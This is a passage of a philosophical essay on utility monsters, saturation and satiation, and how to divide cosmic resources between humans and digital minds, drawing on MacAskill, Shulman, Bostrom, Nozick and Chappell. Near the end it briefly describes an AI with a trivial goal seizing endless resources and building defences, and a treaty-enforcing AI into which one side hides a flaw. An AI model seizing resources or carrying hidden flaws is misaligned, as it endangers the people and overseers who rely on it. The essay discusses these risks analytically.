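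How much saturation helps the 8 billion people in the worked example depends on the number of copies. If saturation reduces the value of a copy's marginal welfare to a fraction *w* of a person's, each person keeps *e*/(*aw*) units. With *a* = 120, their lives become worth living once *w* falls below 1/44. On the curve *x*/(*x* + 1), that happens when there are 5.6 times as many copies as it takes to realise half of the available value. But MacAskill suggests that reaching the halfway point might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. He counts this in the view's favour, because the view then agrees with ordinary utilitarianism about ordinary populations. If so, however, a trillion copies would lose almost none of their value, and people would get almost no protection.

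The copies must also be unlike us. If they closely imitate human minds, they saturate the part of the landscape where human experiences lie, so the value of human welfare falls along with the value of theirs. The two discounts then cancel, and each person is back to *e*/*a* units.

### Distant lives and other objections

If near-duplicates add less and less, the value of a life here depends on who lives elsewhere. Critics ask why a decision about future people should depend on what life was like in ancient Egypt, or on how many aliens there are. MacAskill accepts that any theory that values variety has this feature, but thinks his has a mild form of it. Each experience affects the value only of others very similar to it, so aliens matter to our choices only if their experiences closely resemble those we might create. If trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed,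 he thinks it would be natural to prefer making something new.

When deciding what to create, it is reasonable to give a copy's welfare less weight because similar minds are doing well in another galaxy. That is much harder to justify to a copy that already exists and is asking for energy.

A reader of MacAskill's replies raised a worse problem. If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every kind of experience already occurs infinitely often, so every region is already saturated and nothing anyone does can add value. Forethought concedes in its draft that we may live in such a universe. MacAskill leans towards using a number system with infinitesimals, so that a good act still makes an infinitely small improvement. Choosing between feeding a person and running another copy would then require comparing infinitesimals.

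The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the monoculture to the varied world makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill answers that the value of variety lies in the pattern of the whole, as the value of art or wilderness might. He adds that a person planning a very long life would not choose to repeat its best moment forever. His answer will not persuade anyone who thinks that something can be valuable only if it benefits someone.

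MacAskill himself regards suffering as the greatest difficulty. If the harm of bad experiences saturates too, then once a great many copies are in agony, adding more does hardly any further harm. That implication is alarming when anyone can copy minds at will. If the harm does not saturate, a large enough quantity of mild misery can outweigh any amount of bliss.

### Value and total resources

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views by how the greatest achievable value grows with the resources a civilisation controls. This value can grow in proportion to resources (linear), more slowly (sublinear) or faster (superlinear), and it may or may not have an upper bound. They set superlinear views aside as very implausible.

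On linear views, the copying argument applies to the whole reachable universe. If each region of space contributes value independently, some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. A perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the value possible in the reachable universe.

If a bound applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains many other civilisations, then everything humans and their descendants do changes the total only slightly. Even a strongly curved line is nearly straight over such a short stretch, so the view is linear in practice. A bound matters more if it applies only to the difference our own civilisation makes, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views have serious problems of their own.

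Putting an upper bound on the value of total welfare also doesn't by itself protect anyone when there is a fixed stock to divide. Suppose value always increases with total welfare but levels off below a ceiling. The division with the highest total welfare still has the highest value, so each person still gets *e*/*a* units. The ceiling does affect which gambles are worth taking.

The result is different if good and bad lives go into separate sums and only the good sum has a ceiling, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider perhaps the least implausible bounded view. Once the copies have brought the good sum close to its ceiling, another happy copy adds almost nothing, while relieving a person's misery still counts in full. Resources therefore go to people until their welfare reaches zero. Beyond that point they go to the copies, because a person's positive welfare would be added to the same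 nearly full sum, and the copies produce more welfare per unit of resources. If *a* is above 2.7, each person gets exactly one unit.

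## What satiation protects and what it does not

People's own diminishing returns can also protect them. If a second fortune adds little to a person's welfare, a rich enough civilisation can give everyone one fortune and leave nearly all the remaining resources to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise along these lines.

### Three ways to divide everything

They compare three policies:

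- (A) humans get all resources;
- (B) super-beneficiaries get all resources;
- (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares three ways to divide resources between humans and digital minds that gain far more welfare from them. Option A gives everything to humans, B gives everything to the digital minds, and C gives the digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. According to the paper, a total utilitarian would consider C about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human perspective, C may be over 90% as desirable as A, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

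The first figure is right if super-beneficiaries have constant returns as a group, which copying would give them. The second figure depends on how rich the world becomes and how fast human returns diminish, and Shulman and Bostrom don't calculate it.

Suppose the stock is the Sun's entire output, which NASA's *Basic Facts about the Sun* puts at 3.83 × 10^26 watts. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 trillion watts. The Sun's output is therefore about 2 × 10^13 times present human energy use. Under C, humanity would have 2 billion times as much energy as today. Each of 8 billion people would get nearly 5 trillion watts, about a quarter of what all of humanity uses now.

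If energy affects human welfare the way income does, and we count only gains over today, then with logarithmic welfare C brings a gain of ln(2 × 10^9), or 21.4, and A brings ln(2 × 10^13), or 30.6, so C is only 70% as good as A.

A larger stock helps little. Cutting the human share to a ten-thousandth lowers human welfare by ln 10,000, or 9.2, however large the stock is. For this loss to be no more than a tenth of the possible gain, the possible gain must be at least 92, which requires a stock 10^40 times present energy use. If people and digital minds shared the light of 20 billion galaxies, roughly the number within reach, each as bright as 100 billion Suns, the stock would be 4 × 10^34 times present use. C would then be only 88% as good as A.

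The next table gives the percentage of their possible gain that humans get from different shares of the Sun's output.

| Human share | η = 0 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 70% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 85% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 92% | 99.97% |

At η = 1.26, the estimate from happiness surveys, Shulman and Bostrom's claim is easily true. It requires only a curvature above about 1.08, and the survey estimate's whole confidence interval lies above that. But 2 billion times the average income is far beyond what anyone surveyed had. If each extra 1% of income kept adding 0.006 points of satisfaction, C would add nearly 13 points on a scale that stops at 10. At η = 1.26 it would add about 2.3. The smaller number looks more believable, though a satisfaction scale is weak evidence about lives so unlike those it has been used to rate.

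A larger human share makes the compromise safer. With logarithmic welfare, 4.7% of the Sun's output would give humans 90% of their possible gain and leave super-beneficiaries the other 95.3%. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) repeats the three policies and suggests some minimums, in order of decreasing plausibility: everybody should have a fantastically good life, everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and humanity should control a significant fraction of the total, such as 10%. A quadrillionth each comes to 0.0008% for 8 billion people, less than a tenth of their share under C. A 10% share would give humans at least 90% of their possible gain even with logarithmic welfare.

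At η = 0.5, no division comes close to satisfying both sides. Humans would need 81% of the stock to get 90% of their possible gain, and no split gives both sides more than 62% of their possible gains.

Human welfare returns could also diminish more slowly as people get richer. Bostrom and Shulman list extreme longevity among the benefits of advanced AI for humans, along with much greater mental speed for people who move their minds onto computers. These same benefits give digital minds nearly constant returns. For someone who can turn energy into extra centuries of life, each as good as the last, C would be only 0.01% as good as A. The compromise therefore works best for people who stay roughly as they are now. Still, even the most ambitious uploaded human would hardly be deprived, with 2 billion times today's energy.

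### Why a cheap share is not an entitlement

A strict maximiser might not give someone a share even if doing so would sacrifice little. On the hardware described earlier, at 625 watts for each brain-equivalent, one person's share under C could run 7.7 billion digital minds, nearly as many as there are people alive. Shulman and Bostrom accept that, on a simple utilitarian view, once super-beneficiaries exist we ought to transfer everything to them and let humanity perish, unless we are still useful.

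The mathematician Olle Häggström made this point against an earlier version of the compromise. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and he suggested setting aside the Milky Way for humans and their descendants. This would give up only a tiny fraction of the possible pleasure, so Bostrom thought that someone could prefer it and still place great weight on morality. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Häggström (2014) replies that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so what happens elsewhere is irrelevant. Keeping the preserve might mean 10^24 thriving beings there instead of 10^45 even happier ones, which for a hedonistic utilitarian would be by far the worst act anyone had ever committed. He suggests that pointing to the other galaxies may be like excusing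 a murder because billions of people are still alive.

This seems right as an argument about what maximisation requires. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the Milky Way and doesn't conclude that we should give it up. But anyone with that preference needs a reason for it other than total welfare. Shulman and Bostrom mention several such reasons.

One reason to leave humans a share is that utilitarianism might be wrong. Suppose human welfare is logarithmic in resources, and someone gives 99% credence to maximising total welfare and 1% to a view on which only existing humans matter. They score every division of resources from 0 to 1 on each view, with 1 for the best division on that view. Their expected score is then highest if humans get 0.033% of the Sun's output, three times their share under C. Even 0.3% credence in the second view would justify the original 0.01%.

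The result depends on scoring both views from 0 to 1. If the person instead compares them in units of welfare, the 6 × 10^19 digital minds that could run on humanity's share outweigh a 1% chance that only the humans matter. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would give the super-beneficiaries everything even if this is probably not the best use of resources, but they find it more plausible that humans should keep something.

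Two other reasons are moral pluralism and bargaining. People who disagree about ethics may be able to accept C even if they would fight over A and B, and whoever wants to create super-beneficiaries may need the consent of people who would otherwise stop them. But people could lose that bargaining power once digital minds vastly outnumber them and think faster, and the digital minds may then have no practical reason to honour the agreement. Shulman and Bostrom think keeping the arrangement stable is the harder part of the problem, and they warn that an ethics based on bargaining power comes close to "might makes right".

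Property rights would come closer to giving people an entitlement. Many non-utilitarian theories hold that nobody may take a person's possessions just because someone else would benefit more. This would protect people's homes and savings, but not a share of the Sun, which hardly anybody can claim to own.

Shulman and Bostrom also point out that societies already protect minorities who are expensive to support, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The first two examples are the most persuasive. Few people think a disabled person's support should end as soon as the money could do more good elsewhere. But this is a reason to reject strict maximisation, so a strict maximiser will not accept it.

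### Compromise between different curves

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill explain when such deals are worth making. Suppose most people have common-sense values that one galaxy could almost fully satisfy, while a minority wants as much total welfare as possible. If the majority gets the Milky Way and the minority gets every other accessible galaxy, each group gets a nearly perfect future by its own standards. This division resembles Bostrom's, but because it is a trade, neither group has to think the other's use of resources is good.

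The gains from trade come from the difference between the two groups' returns. If both groups value resources linearly and want different things, each would do about as well keeping its resources as trading them. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow an exception when the same resources can serve both groups. For example, if one group values bliss and the other wisdom, they might agree to create beings that have both.

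The mathematician John Nash's bargaining rule shows how much the curves matter. It picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains from agreeing. Suppose humans and advocates of super-beneficiaries bargain over the Sun's output, and that without a deal humans stay at today's energy use and the advocates get nothing. If human welfare is logarithmic and the advocates' goal is linear, humans get 3.5% of the output, which gives them 89% of their possible gain and the advocates 96.5% of theirs. If both are linear, each side gets half of the output and half of its possible gain.

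The timing of the bargain also matters. Someone might have rapidly diminishing returns to ordinary comforts and also a weak but insatiable wish, such as owning as many galaxies as possible. Today they might settle for the comforts. Once they are very rich, they have all the comforts they can use, and only the wish for galaxies is left to bargain over. Reaching an agreement before people become rich would therefore require much smaller concessions.

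Moorhouse and MacAskill worry most about threats. One side could threaten to create something the other considers terrible, such as huge numbers of suffering animals, unless it is given resources. If bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, or take fewer resources to produce, carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of what compromise achieves. They recommend trying hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifice.

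### Minds that satiate early

Designers could also try to protect people by making only minds that need few resources. Such minds could still live well. The quickly sated monster reached a welfare of almost a million with less than 15 of the 1,000 units, because it had a high ceiling and a small satiation scale. A society that made only a limited number of such minds would have super-beneficiaries but little reason to take anything from humans.

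This works only if every source of a mind's welfare satiates. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about an AI's goals. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but won't then stockpile oxygen for life. The same diver may also want to make the world better, which has no obvious end. Adding an insatiable preference to any number of satiable ones makes the whole set insatiable. Likewise, a mind's marginal welfare can't fall below that of its slowest-satiating part. The monster whose marginal welfare settled at 0.5 was such a mind, and it left each person with 0.69 units however large the stock became.

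According to the same page, even an AI whose only goal was to paint one car red could find uses for endless resources, such as repeatedly checking that the car was red and building defences against anyone who might ever paint it blue. But if someone were dividing resources by how much welfare they produce, a one-in-a-billion improvement in the car's security would lose out to almost any human need. A mind whose welfare has practically satiated may therefore have no strong claim to more resources and still be dangerous if it can seize them.

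Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers satisfy an existing AI's unintended preferences whenever doing so takes few resources, to avoid needlessly turning a cooperative AI into an adversary.

The safeguard fails if someone else makes a mind that never satiates. Suppose 1,000 people share their 1,000 units of resources with a hundred digital minds that each need a hundredth of a unit, or one unit in total. If another mind arrives that gains a constant 2 units of welfare from every unit of resources, it has the strongest claim to everything the people hold, however many easily satisfied minds there are. Copying would cause the same problem even if every mind satiated, so the number of minds would also need a limit.

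A total utilitarian might have good reason to break such limits. Shulman and Bostrom note that many views that value new happy lives would treat a failure to create super-beneficiaries as an existential catastrophe. Restricting the world to a few easily satisfied minds would be a failure of that kind. Anyone relying on these limits would therefore have to enforce them against people who sincerely believe that breaking them would do enormous good.

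Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to govern what happens on any hardware able to run digital minds, including privately owned computers. They suggest that AI inspectors could search a machine and then forget everything except whether they had found a crime. AIs built to enforce a treaty might also keep it stable for a very long time. But if two sides that distrust each other build such an AI together, the more skilled side might hide a flaw in it. One remedy is for the less skilled side to build it and the other to inspect it, but the less skilled side may not be able to build one.

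### Whether it is wrong to design desires

Some philosophers would object to this kind of design even if it worked. Alexander Pruss (2026) argues that we make artifacts to serve our purposes, and that making a person to serve a purpose treats that person as a mere means. He thinks this holds even if the purpose is for the person to live freely. Whoever designs a digital person also decides its basic purposes in life, and Pruss thinks nobody has a right to that kind of control. If he is right, designing an insatiable digital person would be wrong too, so his argument is no reason to prefer one.

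Shulman and Bostrom compare designing a digital mind's preferences with engineering a future child's genes to give it particular desires, a practice many people find troubling. They see two differences. Parents can leave a child's natural inclinations alone, but a programmer has to choose some objective, and there may be no neutral default. An engineered child might also have deeper desires that conflict with the engineered ones, and so live with guilt or frustration. Designers might be able to avoid this in a digital mind by giving it a more unified set of desires.

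In their later paper, they say that giving AIs specific motivations is not wrong in general, though some ways of doing it may be. They would not rely on the AI's consent alone, because designers can engineer consent. A mind that is content to be exploited could also be copied many times, creating an underclass. They add that designers should try not to make minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

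Schwitzgebel (2025) argues in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* that persons with proper self-respect can't be relied on to defer to others when their own interests are at stake. He thinks we shouldn't design an AI with human-like moral standing to be so deferential, even if it would be happy.

His objection is weaker if designers protect humans by making a mind that gains nothing from a second unit of energy. It is stronger if they make one that would gain a great deal but gladly gives the unit to a human, because only that mind puts others' interests above its own. The generous mind also does less to solve the original problem. The unit would still add more to its welfare than to the human's, so a strict utilitarian would have to overrule its generosity. The mind that gains nothing from the unit has no interest to give up, so it can leave the energy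 to others and still respect itself.

Nozick raised a related question just after he introduced the monster. He asked whether it would be all right to breed "natural slaves who would be contented with their lots", and left the question open. But he had already argued that an existing person has claims even against a creator who made that person in order to violate those claims. On that view, a designer can't remove a digital person's claims by making it for some purpose. A mind that satiates early would still have those claims, but fewer needs for them to cover.

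### What Nozick objected to

Ponthiere argues that the compromise would not answer Nozick even if it held and every digital mind satiated early, so that humans kept all they could want. How much a monster leaves to others matters for one criticism of utilitarianism, but Ponthiere reads Nozick as objecting to the reason for taking anything at all. On this reading, people are separate beings who deserve respect, so the state may not make some suffer because others respond more strongly to resources. Nozick would therefore object to taking from short-lived Australians to benefit long-lived ones, even though the short-lived would keep at least 83% of an equal share.

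Just before introducing the utility monster, Nozick considers the principle that we may make a person suffer to spare an animal slightly greater suffering. He calls this principle "unacceptably strong", even when the one spared is another person. The principle applies even without a utility monster, and however small the harm.

But Ponthiere goes further than the text when he concludes that differences in sensitivity are ethically irrelevant. If a crate of food washes ashore and nobody owns it, surely one person's starvation is a reason to give it to them rather than to someone who has just eaten. A defender of side constraints can agree, and object only to taking food that already belongs to the other person. Most of the Sun's output is more like the unowned crate, so diminishing returns could help decide who gets it without violating anyone's rights.

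Nozick's image of the monster's maw suggests that the monster consumes people themselves, which is worse than taking their property. His comparison with animals fits this reading, because he is discussing what people do to the animals they eat, not how they share resources with them. On this interpretation, how much the monster gains from each victim matters, not how fast its returns to food or energy diminish.

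Diminishing returns on victims would not be much comfort either. Suppose the monster gains a million lives' worth of welfare from the first person it eats, half as much from the second, a third as much from the third, and so on. Maximising total welfare then means feeding it a million people, or 0.0125% of a population of 8 billion, because after that each victim would lose more than the monster gains. A monster with logarithmic welfare that is a million times as efficient as a human would take the same fraction of the world's resources, but each person would give up only $1.25 out of $10,000, whereas here the whole loss falls on the million people who are eaten.

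Satiation limits how much a person eats at each meal, but it doesn't protect the animals already killed for that meal. According to Forethought, factory farms were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year by 2025.

If Ghatanathoah is right that Nozick's monster is simply a being without diminishing returns, then restoring diminishing returns removes that particular monster. It still leaves the permission to sacrifice one being whenever another gains more, which is what a defender of side constraints rejects.

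### A monster in agony

Chappell offers utilitarians a different reply. He thinks Nozick's example gets its distinctive force from setting one individual's interests against everyone else's. He tests this with his negative utility monster, which uses resources very efficiently because it starts in torment. To keep rights out of the example, he supposes that nobody owns the resources yet. He then finds it very plausible that giving the monster everything is correct.

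The case of the tormented monster is a good answer to anyone who thinks it absurd for one being's interests to outweigh everyone else's combined. It also counts against the view that sensitivity to resources is ethically irrelevant, since the monster's claim to them depends on that sensitivity. But Chappell sets rights aside, so the case can't show that Nozick was wrong about them.

Chappell then asks whether people should also give up what they already have, even if they die as a result. He stipulates that there will be no future generations either way, so only the last few years of existing lives are at stake. He grants that the utilitarian answer is "much less obviously correct" in this case, but he still defends it. He suggests that people may be favouring themselves merely because they happen to have the resources.

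That is a fair challenge to people with large fortunes, because who holds a fortune is partly luck. It is much less convincing when applied to people's bodies and lives. My kidneys aren't just resources I happened to hold when the monster arrived. Chappell reverses an intuition about sharing things, and that intuition doesn't clearly reverse when the monster needs people's bodies or lives.

Chappell's own explanation is that benefits seem to matter more when they go to someone who is worse off, a view called prioritarianism. If so, his case gives little support to the claims of the super-beneficiaries in policy B. They either live in bliss already or don't exist yet, and a human left with almost nothing would be worse off than any of them. Digital minds in misery would have a much stronger claim. Shulman and Bostrom want any compromise to include measures against producing misery with superhuman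 efficiency, even if those measures leave humans somewhat worse off.

Chappell discusses a case in which the monster has a welfare of −220 and nine other people have −200 each. Each of ten units of resources can raise the monster's welfare by 2 or another person's by 1. Giving all ten to the monster brings everyone to −200, while giving one to each leaves the monster at −218 and the others at −199. Chappell prefers the first division because the monster is the worst off and also gains the most from each unit. Some people would still prefer the second, which spreads help more widely, but it seems fairer only if fairness means giving everyone the same thing whatever they need.

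Giving priority to the worst off faces a version of the same problem, which Chappell credits to the philosopher Theron Pummer. If one being is badly enough off, relieving its suffering even slightly could justify great harm to everyone else. Such a "priority monster" could be worse than an ordinary person at turning resources into welfare and still take nearly everything, because each small gain would carry so much moral weight.
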